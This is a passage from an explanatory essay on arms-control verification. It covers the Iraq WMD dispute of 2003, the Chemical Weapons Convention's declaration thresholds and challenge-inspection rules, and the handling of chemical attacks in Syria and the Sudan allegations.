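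Negroponte also said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any country from enforcing earlier resolutions on its own. The British statement avoided the question of a second vote, saying only that Britain "would expect the Security Council to meet its responsibilities". The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, says this ambiguity was needed to reach consensus. The vote was unanimous even though Council members disagreed about who would decide on war.

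On February 24, 2003, John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, said it was "abundantly clear" that Iraq had refused to disarm, and he presented a new draft resolution with Britain and Spain, according to USINFO's *U.S. Looks Forward to Prompt Adoption of New Iraq Resolution* (2003). France, Russia and others wanted inspections to continue. Britain then offered a compromise of specific tests and a tight timetable, but the sponsors abandoned the draft on March 17 without a vote, according to the Acronym Institute's *Withdrawal of Spain-UK-US Resolution on Iraq, March 17* (2003). The invasion began three days later.

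The British government argued that a further material breach by Iraq revived Resolution 678, which had authorized force against it in 1990. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised on March 7 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. A week later his office asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what he had based that view on.

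### The aluminum tubes

The best-known technical evidence against Iraq was its order for about 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA helped intercept some of them in Jordan in 2001. Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in diameter, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were casings for artillery rockets.

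American agencies disagreed about this. The Defense Intelligence Agency sided with the CIA, and Army analysts thought the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's leading centrifuge experts, judged that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, because the walls were too thick and Iraq had used tubes of the same size and alloy in rockets since the 1980s. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department. Both dissents appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, but the majority concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and treated the tubes as strong evidence. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

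The CIA's suspicion had some basis. In 1985 American officials had tried to stop Pakistani agents from buying aluminum tubes in West Germany, and those tubes probably were for centrifuges. When American officials raised Pervez's steel with Zia, he said it had 20 or more other uses. A dual-use purchase is a weak proxy because honest and dishonest buyers may order the same thing, so its interpretation depends heavily on what else is known about the buyer.

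IAEA inspectors settled the question by obtaining Iraq's rocket designs, purchasing files and committee minutes, and by interviewing the engineers. From these they learned why Iraq had asked for such exact measurements, which the CIA had found suspicious in a simple rocket. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and that Iraq could hardly have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. After more than 200 inspections, he had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program.

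### How missing records became evidence

The other inspectors, who covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had a harder task. Hans Blix, who had asked for the special inspection of North Korea in 1993, led them. By March 2003 they had found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq was destroying those missiles under supervision. Blix had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons but could not rule them out, and he estimated that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

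Many of those questions came from comparing documents. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran during the 1980s, while an Iraqi air force document gave a figure of 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix called them unaccounted for, and warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that such weapons existed. But the ceasefire terms required Iraq to explain the difference. Negroponte had told the Council in November that every act of non-compliance would show that Iraq "has no intention of disarming", and on that view an unexplained gap counted against Iraq even if nobody had found the bombs.

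There was a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on Iraq, because it had hidden much of its nuclear work before 1991 and had denied having a biological weapons program until 1995. It also controlled the sites, the staff and the files. South Africa had shown that a government could give up its bombs and, by opening its records, persuade inspectors that it had done so.

Iraq had made it nearly impossible to account for its banned weapons. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of them without inspectors present and kept few usable records. For much of this material, a missing file was therefore not evidence of hidden weapons, because a disarmed Iraq probably would not have had the file. Some true explanations were also dangerous to give. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, later reported that scientists had dumped anthrax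 near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it.

The length of the list made things worse. In March 2003 Blix's staff sorted the open questions into 29 groups. Suppose that a fully disarmed government had a 95 percent chance of documenting its case on each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of clearing the whole list would be

0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23,

so it would fail more than three times in four. The 95 percent is invented and real questions overlap, but a rule that treats any unresolved item as a breach will catch many honest states if the list is long. One of the tests in Britain's compromise proposal could not have been met at all. It required Iraq to hand over its mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist.

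The Iraq Survey Group's main report, in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had been ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Some suspicion was therefore justified, even though Iraq did not have the weapons.

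### The same burden, opposite errors

Both arrangements formally required someone to show that weapons were absent. In Pakistan's case, this was the U.S. president, who wanted to meet the requirement and could do so with a signature. Iraq had to satisfy governments that were preparing to invade it. Who carries the burden of proof matters less than one might think unless the rule also names a judge who does not gain from the answer.

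Much of the difference comes from how harmful leaders thought each kind of error would be. For Reagan, the harm of a false alarm (*F* in the earlier test) included damage to the war effort in Afghanistan. If he thought a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed Pakistani bomb, he would have needed 90 percent certainty before cutting aid. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders feared a missed crossing far more than before, so a much lower probability seemed enough. Weighing harms in this way is legitimate, but the Pressler Amendment required a factual finding, so Reagan could take the harms into account only by reading "possess" narrowly. In Iraq's case, fear of a missed crossing led American leaders to find a breach on the basis of unanswered questions.

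The burden of proof can also vary with the response. Under the 1991 terms, Iraq's failure to account for its weapons kept sanctions in place. The sanctions were harsh on ordinary Iraqis, but the Council could have lifted them if the doubts proved wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain used much the same standard to justify an invasion, which nobody could undo. A better rule would have accepted unresolved doubt as grounds for extending the inspections but required positive evidence of weapons before going to war.

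There was time for that, at least on the nuclear question. The 2002 intelligence estimate, which overstated Iraq's program, still judged that Iraq probably could not make a bomb before 2007 to 2009 unless it got fissile material from abroad. The strongest argument against waiting was that Iraq had readmitted inspectors only under threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep so many troops in the Gulf indefinitely. But Blix was asking for months of further inspections, and the earliest date in that estimate was nearly four years away.

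## The Chemical Weapons Convention: listed quantities and challenge inspections

Like Iraq's aluminum tubes, most ingredients of chemical weapons have more than one use. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics and pesticides. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. A stock of phosgene, unlike a stock of weapons-grade uranium, is therefore not suspicious in itself, because the country may only be making plastics.

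The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It also gives inspectors lists of named chemicals with quantities they can check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections for 193 member states.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article II, any toxic chemical or ingredient of one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. According to the treaty text published by India's national authority, NACWC, permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses unconnected with chemical weapons. A cylinder of chlorine that is legal at a waterworks would therefore be illegal if an air force stored it to drop on people.

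This rule, usually called the general-purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot observe intentions. The rule's reference to quantities helps a little. If a town needs 50 tonnes of chlorine a year and its waterworks buys 500, someone has to explain the excess, although the explanation may be innocent.

Equipment can be better evidence of a violation than the chemical itself. In September 2026, former inspectors looked at photographs and videos that reportedly showed Sudan's army filling chlorine bombs. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National (2026) that adapting gas canisters to disperse a toxic gas breaks the treaty "straight away", whether or not anyone uses them.

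### Three schedules and a fourth category

The treaty's three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial uses, while Schedule 3 chemicals are made in bulk by industry. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because such plants could often switch to making weapons. Each category has one threshold above which a government must declare a plant and another above which inspectors may visit it.

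| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g, for a research or medical laboratory | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, one specially marked chemical | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | PFIB, a toxic by-product of making Teflon | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
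| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

If a plant makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year for a plastics factory, its government does not have to declare it unless the plant's other products pass a threshold. If output rises to 31 tonnes, the government must declare the site every year and state what the phosgene is for. It reports the amount only as one of five ranges, listed in the treaty text on acts.co.za, and the lowest is 30 to 200 tonnes. The declaration is therefore the same at 31 tonnes as at 199, and inspectors do not visit the plant at either level.

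At 201 tonnes the plant becomes eligible for inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, with some weighting, so years may pass before it picks this one. The government then gets at least five days' notice. According to NACWC, the inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration and that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

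The 29 tonnes of phosgene that did not have to be declared would have filled about 2,000 of the gas drums that British mortars fired in the First World War. The IAEA's significant quantity started from an estimate of how much material a bomb requires, whereas the chemical thresholds reflect how much paperwork and inspection industry could bear. A plant below them may therefore still be dangerous. However, the convention's general ban applies at any quantity, so a phosgene bomb is illegal even if the plant that supplied it made too little to declare.

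The thresholds also differ in how easily an owner can evade them. Schedule 3 counts production in the previous year and planned production for the next. For Schedule 2, the text published by the Federation of American Scientists counts any of the previous three years, and includes chemicals that a plant produced, processed or consumed. A Schedule 2 plant that cuts its output for a single year therefore remains open to inspection.

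Chlorine is the largest gap. It is not on any schedule, and the fourth category covers only organic chemicals, which excludes chlorine because it contains no carbon. A chlorine plant of any size can therefore operate without declaring anything. Scheduling chlorine would bring a huge number of ordinary plants under the declaration rules and reveal little, since the few tonnes an army might divert would go unnoticed in normal trade.

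Inspectors already spend much of their time on the fourth category. NACWC counts 383 industrial inspections in India up to June 2024, 217 of them at plants in that category and only 15 at Schedule 1 facilities.

### How fast the list can change: Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the program, revealed its existence in the early 1990s and published chemical structures for the agents in a 2008 memoir. The convention's schedules still did not list Novichoks in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

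The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1 that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The member states adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They were the first additions to the schedules since governments signed the treaty in 1993.

The new list came 27 months after the attack, which is fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members, but more than a quarter of a century after Mirzayanov's first disclosures. Governments had known about the agents for much of that time but were reluctant to discuss them, apparently in part because publicly listing them would show other people what to make.

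The general ban had covered Novichoks from the start, but the delay in listing them affected what governments had to report. Before June 2020 these agents were treated as unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus and fluorine, so the threshold for declaring a plant that made them was 30 tonnes, even though a few milligrams can kill. The broad ban made the late listing tolerable, but inspectors could not use it to work out where to look. The new entries mostly describe families of related molecules, which makes it harder to design around them by changing a few atoms.

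### The challenge inspection

Routine inspections go only to declared plants, but any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory or under that member's control. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the basic rules and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

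1. A member sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, on which 41 members sit. It names the country, the site and the point of entry, and explains the suspected breach and the evidence for it.
2. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it is complete. If it is, preparations begin.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
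4. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the point of entry. No citizen of either the accusing or the accused state can be on the team.
5. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording vehicles that leave the site. Within 36 hours it must bring the team to the edge of the site, where the inspectors take over the monitoring of exits and can collect air and soil samples.
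6. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate. The state must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after it arrived in the country.
7. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.
8. The team files a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and a final report follows. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

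A state that uses every delay can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days, including the minimum notice period. That is much shorter than the seven weeks between Hans Blix's request for a special inspection in North Korea and the IAEA Board's finding. It may still be long enough to drive away a few truckloads of filled canisters, since inspectors might not be watching the gates for the first two days. A production line, or the residue it leaves in drains and soil, is harder to remove.

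The most unusual part is the voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the United States asked to inspect a site in Sudan while both sat on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to oppose the inspection to stop it. Nine members could let it proceed by abstaining or failing to respond in time. Like the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the rule makes inaction favor the accuser.

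The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, does the reverse by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an on-site inspection. An abstention therefore works against an inspection, rather than in its favor as under the chemical treaty.

### Managed access

Governments would probably have rejected inspections anywhere at such short notice if they could not protect military and commercial secrets. "Managed access" lets the inspected state negotiate what inspectors see inside the boundary. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

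Despite these rights, the state must allow the greatest access it can, and it may not use secrecy to hide a breach. If it keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing inside breaches the Convention, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The final report records how much access the state gave, so the Council can take obstruction into account.

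A challenge inspection is supposed to enforce the general ban, but one of the permitted protections lets the state limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. Before June 2020, analysis on those terms might have missed a Novichok agent, and it would still miss chlorine. Inspectors could also look for modified canisters and interview staff, and investigations of alleged use follow a separate part of the rules.

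### Nobody has asked for one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or used the related procedure for investigating alleged chemical weapons use, since the treaty took effect in 1997. No request appears to have followed by the end of November 2026, although the allegations against Sudan seem to be just the kind of case the procedure was written for.

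Sudan's air force allegedly dropped chlorine on a military base and an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024, during the country's civil war. In April 2025 the United States announced its own determination that Sudan had used chemical weapons. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the United States published no evidence and that Sudan complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW. The determination triggered sanctions under a 1991 American law. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that the United States added more sanctions in July 2026, when its ambassador to the OPCW called on Sudan to give inspectors "unhindered, transparent access". The treaty entitles the United States to demand that access at 12 hours' notice.

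By September 2026, more information was available. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* investigation, based on material from Middle Eastern security officials, that pointed to 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. Experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said confirming it would require access to sites and witnesses. A separate team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses and found their accounts credible, but could not establish that anyone had used chemical weapons. Sudan denies the allegations, and its national committee said it had found no evidence for them.

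### Why not?

The cost of being wrong is probably a large part of the explanation. The treaty's formal penalty for abuse is mild, since the Council only has to consider whether the accuser should pay some of the bill. The political cost could be much higher, especially for the United States after Iraq, and an accusation can fail even when it is true. Suppose that a government is 80 percent sure that a rival has chemical weapons, and that if it does, there is an even chance they will still be at the named site when inspectors get in. The inspection then has only a 40 percent chance of finding them. If it finds nothing, the probability that the rival has weapons should fall only from 80 percent to

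0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 67 percent,

but the rival will announce that inspectors have cleared it. The numbers are invented. Still, they show why a government with fairly good intelligence might prefer sanctions, which do not put its evidence to a public test.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation for large powers, because any member can demand an inspection in return and managed access protects secrets only in part. The United States clearly worried about this. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. However, the fear explains less about Sudan's neighbors, which have few chemical secrets to protect, and states already knew in 1993 that the right to inspect would be mutual.

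The third explanation is that governments have quieter options, which under Article IX they should try first whenever possible. A member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to reply. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the member can request a special session of all the treaty's parties. Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025) asked the Council in June 2025 to help clarify the reports about Sudan, and allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges Further Probe* mentions similar requests from Chad and Benin. Members have also asked the OPCW for special missions, including in Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. Those four governments wanted the OPCW's help, so nobody had to compel them to grant access.

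The availability of quieter options explains cases like these well, but it is a less convincing explanation where the suspected state controls the site. The OPCW told The National in September 2026 that the clarification process over Sudan was still going on, 15 months after Mauritania's request. In Syria, members relied on specially created missions. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

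Practical problems may also deter governments from requesting a challenge inspection. Inspectors would need safe passage during a war, and the OPCW cannot force its way into a site. By May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies, according to the OPCW. These gaps could delay a team, but they hardly explain why no member has requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades.

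### A strong default that starts too late

Deterrence is a poor explanation for the lack of challenge inspections, because members publicly accuse each other of breaking the treaty and still do not request them. Each such case gives the next violator more reason to expect that no one will request an inspection. The procedure may still have deterred some countries from hiding a chemical plant, since they knew inspectors could arrive within days, but successful deterrence leaves no record.

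The treaty's drafters worried mainly that the Council would block inspections, and they solved that problem well. But their default rule takes effect only after a request. Until then, inaction favors the suspect, because one government has to volunteer as the accuser. That government bears most of the blame if the inspection finds nothing, while every member benefits if it exposes a breach. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW (2025)).

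Routine inspections avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation. The OPCW can pick a phosgene plant at random without implying anything about its owner, and India has received hundreds of industrial inspections on that basis. Challenge inspections are rare by design, so requesting one is a diplomatic event in itself. If members had requested a few each year from the beginning, including at the sites of friendly states, a request might now carry much less stigma.

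Another remedy would be for members to agree that if a doubt remains after 60 days of clarification, the Director-General automatically sends an inspection team unless three quarters of the Council object. Mauritania's request would then have led to an inspection in Sudan from early August 2025, without any government having to demand one. Hostile states could try to exploit this rule by refusing to accept honest answers, and some members would oppose giving the Director-General that much power. Sudan might also have turned the team away, but the Council would then have had a recorded refusal to consider instead of a clarification still unfinished more than a year later.

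## Chemical weapons use in Syria: a threat, an attack and the search for a finding

President Obama threatened to respond if Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, making the trigger an act rather than a capability. A chemical attack leaves victims, rocket parts and residue in the soil, so it should be easier to confirm than a hidden capability. Inspectors confirmed the largest attack within a month. But no international body had the job of identifying the attacker until 2015, and the United States made its main decisions without an international finding on who was responsible.

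### "A whole bunch"

Obama set the red line on August 20, 2012, in an unscheduled appearance before reporters, when one asked whether he might use American forces to secure Syria's chemical weapons. He said the line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus". Moments later, according to the White House transcript, he warned of "enormous consequences" for "movement on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons".

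A single sarin shell, or a truck moving shells between depots, would cross the second line but not the first. Obama also left the consequences open, so Assad could not tell whether he was risking sanctions or air strikes.

By April 2013 the line had changed again, to any use of chemical weapons or any transfer of them to terrorists. American intelligence agencies already believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used small amounts of sarin, a nerve agent. Even that would cross the line as worded. But in the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, the official said that samples from victims did not show how they had been exposed. He added that the evidence had to be "airtight", given the American record on weapons of mass destruction, an obvious reference to Iraq. The line was now fairly clear, but the standard of proof was so high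 that the president still had plenty of room to wait. One reporter asked whether anyone could ever meet that standard in a war zone, and another asked whether Assad might use the delay to go further.

On June 13, *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* announced "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times in the past year. The attacks had killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, in a war that had killed more than 90,000. Rhodes said the president's calculus had changed, and the United States increased its aid to the Syrian opposition, including its military command, but took no military action.

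Altman's argument about red lines predicts small attacks like these, each too minor to justify a war. It is uncertain whether Assad was deliberately testing the limit. American analysts thought his forces used chemical weapons mainly to break battlefield stalemates. Either way, the small attacks had brought no strike, so he had little reason to expect that the next attack would bring one.

### Ghouta

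Early on August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit opposition-held suburbs in the Ghouta area of Damascus. Three hospitals received about 3,600 patients in three hours. The United States estimated that 1,429 people died, including at least 426 children. The British prime minister, David Cameron, cited at least 350 deaths, from a count that covered only those three hospitals.

Nine days later the United States published its case against the Syrian government in the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons*. According to the assessment, satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack on social media. The assessment also reported that chemical weapons staff had spent the three days before the attack near a site where the government mixed sarin, and that American agencies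 had intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed the attack and worried about what UN inspectors might find.

Outsiders could not check the intercepts. They could more easily weigh the capability argument that Syria's army had sarin and suitable rockets, while nobody had shown that the opposition had either. On September 10, Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) also concluded that government forces were probably responsible.

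UN inspectors were already in Damascus at the time of the Ghouta attack. The UN had set up their mission on March 21, after Syria asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Asal that it blamed on rebels. France and Britain reported other attacks, and the UN insisted on considering all credible allegations. The argument over access lasted for months, and an advance team waited five weeks in Cyprus. The inspectors reached Damascus on August 18, 150 days after the mission was set up and three days before the Ghouta attack. They got to the affected suburbs on August 26 and worked during daily five-hour ceasefires.

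The mission's members witnessed and sealed each sample, and every transfer had a receipt. They would not rely on a government's samples unless they could verify who had handled them. United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reports that France had samples from an attack at Saraqeb that tested positive for sarin, and Russia had some from Khan al-Asal, but the mission could use neither. It confirmed sarin at Saraqeb through an autopsy in Turkey that its own members watched. It never reached Khan al-Asal, where soil samples would have been almost useless after six months.

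On September 16 the mission reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin in Ghouta, as UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013) records. By December it had reviewed 16 allegations, investigated seven and confirmed chemical weapons use in five. Syria's government had reported three of those five incidents, in which its own soldiers were among the victims.

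But the mission could not assign blame, because its task was to establish "whether, not who", as Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, said in the United Nations' *Press Conference on Mission to Investigate Alleged Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2013). Western officials argued that technical details in the Ghouta findings pointed to Assad's forces, according to The Moscow Times (2013), while Russia continued to blame the rebels. The narrow mandate probably helped the inspectors get in, since Syria had to agree to the visit and was unlikely to admit a team that might blame it.

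### London and Washington hesitate

Cameron recalled Parliament on August 29. His motion required the inspectors to report, the Security Council to consider their findings, and the House of Commons to vote again before Britain took part in any strike. British intelligence judged it "highly likely" that Assad's government was responsible for the attack, and counted at least 14 earlier chemical attacks. Cameron conceded that there was "no 100% certainty" about blame. According to Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), one member asked why he wanted to act only now, after 14 attacks. Cameron answered that the latest attack was much larger. He also explained in his speech how Syria differed from Iraq in 2003.

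The motion failed by 285 votes to 272, and Britain dropped out of any strike. An opposition amendment, which Cameron had criticized for not blaming Assad, also failed, by 332 votes to 220, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013).

Two days later Obama announced that he favored a limited strike but would ask Congress to authorize it. He said the operation was "not time-sensitive" (Obama 2013, *Text of President Obama's Speech on Syria*). This was reasonable in military terms, because the strike would punish a past attack and deter the next one, so there was no deadline like the one that applies when a state is close to a bomb. But political support did run out. Congress looked likely to refuse, and neither chamber held a full vote.

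Obama told the country on September 10 that he had resisted military action until the situation "profoundly changed" on August 21 (Obama (2013), in *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria*). His officials had been confident since June that Syria had used sarin, so in practice the threshold for military action had been closer to the use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons than to any use at all.

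### The disarmament deal

On September 9 a reporter in London asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry replied that he could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he was not about to. Russia took up the idea the same day, and by September 14 the two countries had an agreement. OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gives its terms:

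- Syria would list its chemicals, munitions and facilities within a week.
- It would give inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right" to visit any site.
- Syria's production and filling equipment would have to be gone by November.
- Everything else would have to be gone by the middle of 2014.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On September 27 the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council both adopted the plan to eliminate the country's chemical weapons, according to Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*.

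The deal was weak on enforcement. If Syria broke the terms, the Security Council "should impose measures" under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. In *Background Briefing in Geneva*, a State Department briefing, a reporter recalled that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had corrected Kerry over the word "should". Any punishment would need a second resolution, which Russia could veto. Without that resolution nothing would happen, whereas the snapback that negotiators designed for Iran two years later made sanctions the default. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chlorine attacks.

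The removal itself went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Ships took most of them out of the country, and Syria destroyed the rest under supervision. The last shipment left on June 23, 2014, although destruction abroad continued until early 2016.

Critics say Obama damaged American credibility by making a threat and not carrying it out. Leon Panetta, his former defense secretary, later took this view. Critics can also point out that Syrian forces were dropping chlorine by April 2014, before the last shipment had left.

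Kerry and Obama credited the threat of force for the deal, according to Common Dreams (2013). The Arms Control Association argued in *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) that the weapons had become an "enormous liability" to Assad, who could avoid a strike only by giving them up. A strike would have removed far less of the arsenal than the deal, because bombing stored nerve agent risks spreading it.

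The defenders have the better argument about why Syria gave up 1,300 tons of chemicals. Syria had refused to join the treaty for two decades and then agreed within weeks, which is hard to explain if Assad thought the threat was empty. The critics are more convincing about the period after the deal, when the threat of force faded and nothing comparable replaced it when the chlorine attacks began.

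### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

President Trump twice ordered strikes over chemical attacks, both times before inspectors had reported. The times below run from the date of each attack.

| | Ghouta, August 2013 | Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Douma, April 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | Sarin | Sarin | Chlorine |
| Response | Disarmament deal after 24 days | American strike after 3 days | American, British and French strikes after a week |
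| Inspectors confirm use | 26 days | 12 weeks | 11 months |
| International finding of blame | None | Nearly 7 months | 4 years and 9 months |

The attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in northern Syria, killed more than 80 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attacking aircraft had flown from. It relied on its own intelligence about the flight, supported by tests on victims taken to Turkey.

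The evidence on Douma, a suburb of Damascus, was thinner at the time of the strikes. The three governments were confident that Syria had used chlorine, and the US government said some information also pointed to sarin. They hit three sites with about 100 missiles just as OPCW inspectors were arriving in the country. The inspectors later found that the chemical was probably chlorine and detected no nerve agent. Waiting for those findings would have corrected the suggestion of sarin but would not have changed the main charge, that Syria had used chlorine.

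Before Douma, the United States had not used force in response to chlorine attacks, so Assad's forces had found a way around the red line, whether or not they meant to. Obama noted in 2015 that chlorine was not a listed chemical weapon, although using it as one was prohibited. Chlorine also usually kills fewer people than sarin, breaks down quickly and is widely sold, so attacks with it were easier to deny and ignore.

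The number of deaths seems to explain the American responses better than the type of chemical does. The United States launched a strike after chlorine killed more than 40 people at Douma, but not after sarin attacks that killed few people, if any, in the town of Ltamenah in the two weeks before Khan Shaykhun.

The strikes may have had some effect. OPCW inspectors have not publicly confirmed any sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun. Chlorine attacks continued after the 2017 strike and apparently declined after the larger one in 2018, but by then Assad had retaken most of the area around Damascus and had less need for such attacks.

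### Finding a body to assign blame

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and would name a culprit only if the evidence was at least sufficient, meaning credible and reliable. It blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for mustard gas attacks.

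On October 26, 2017, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Important evidence came from data the OPCW had kept on the chemicals Syria surrendered under the 2013 deal. Impurities in the sarin used in the attack matched Syria's own stock of a key ingredient.

Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied partly on samples that passed through opposition hands. The criticism is fair by the standards of the 2013 mission, which had refused unverified samples even from France and Russia. But Syria's government also supplied samples from the crater, and those contained the same sarin, which weakens the criticism.

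Russia had vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before the finding. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the team shut down. The UN's panel of experts on North Korea sanctions ended in much the same way in 2024. When the Security Council must periodically renew an investigative body's mandate, any permanent member that objects to the body's findings can end it with a veto.

Western governments then took the matter to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, more than the required two thirds, to let the organization assign blame itself. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's role. The OPCW then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that they carried out an attack. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this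 standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. It is adequate for imposing sanctions or investigating further, but rather low for justifying military strikes.

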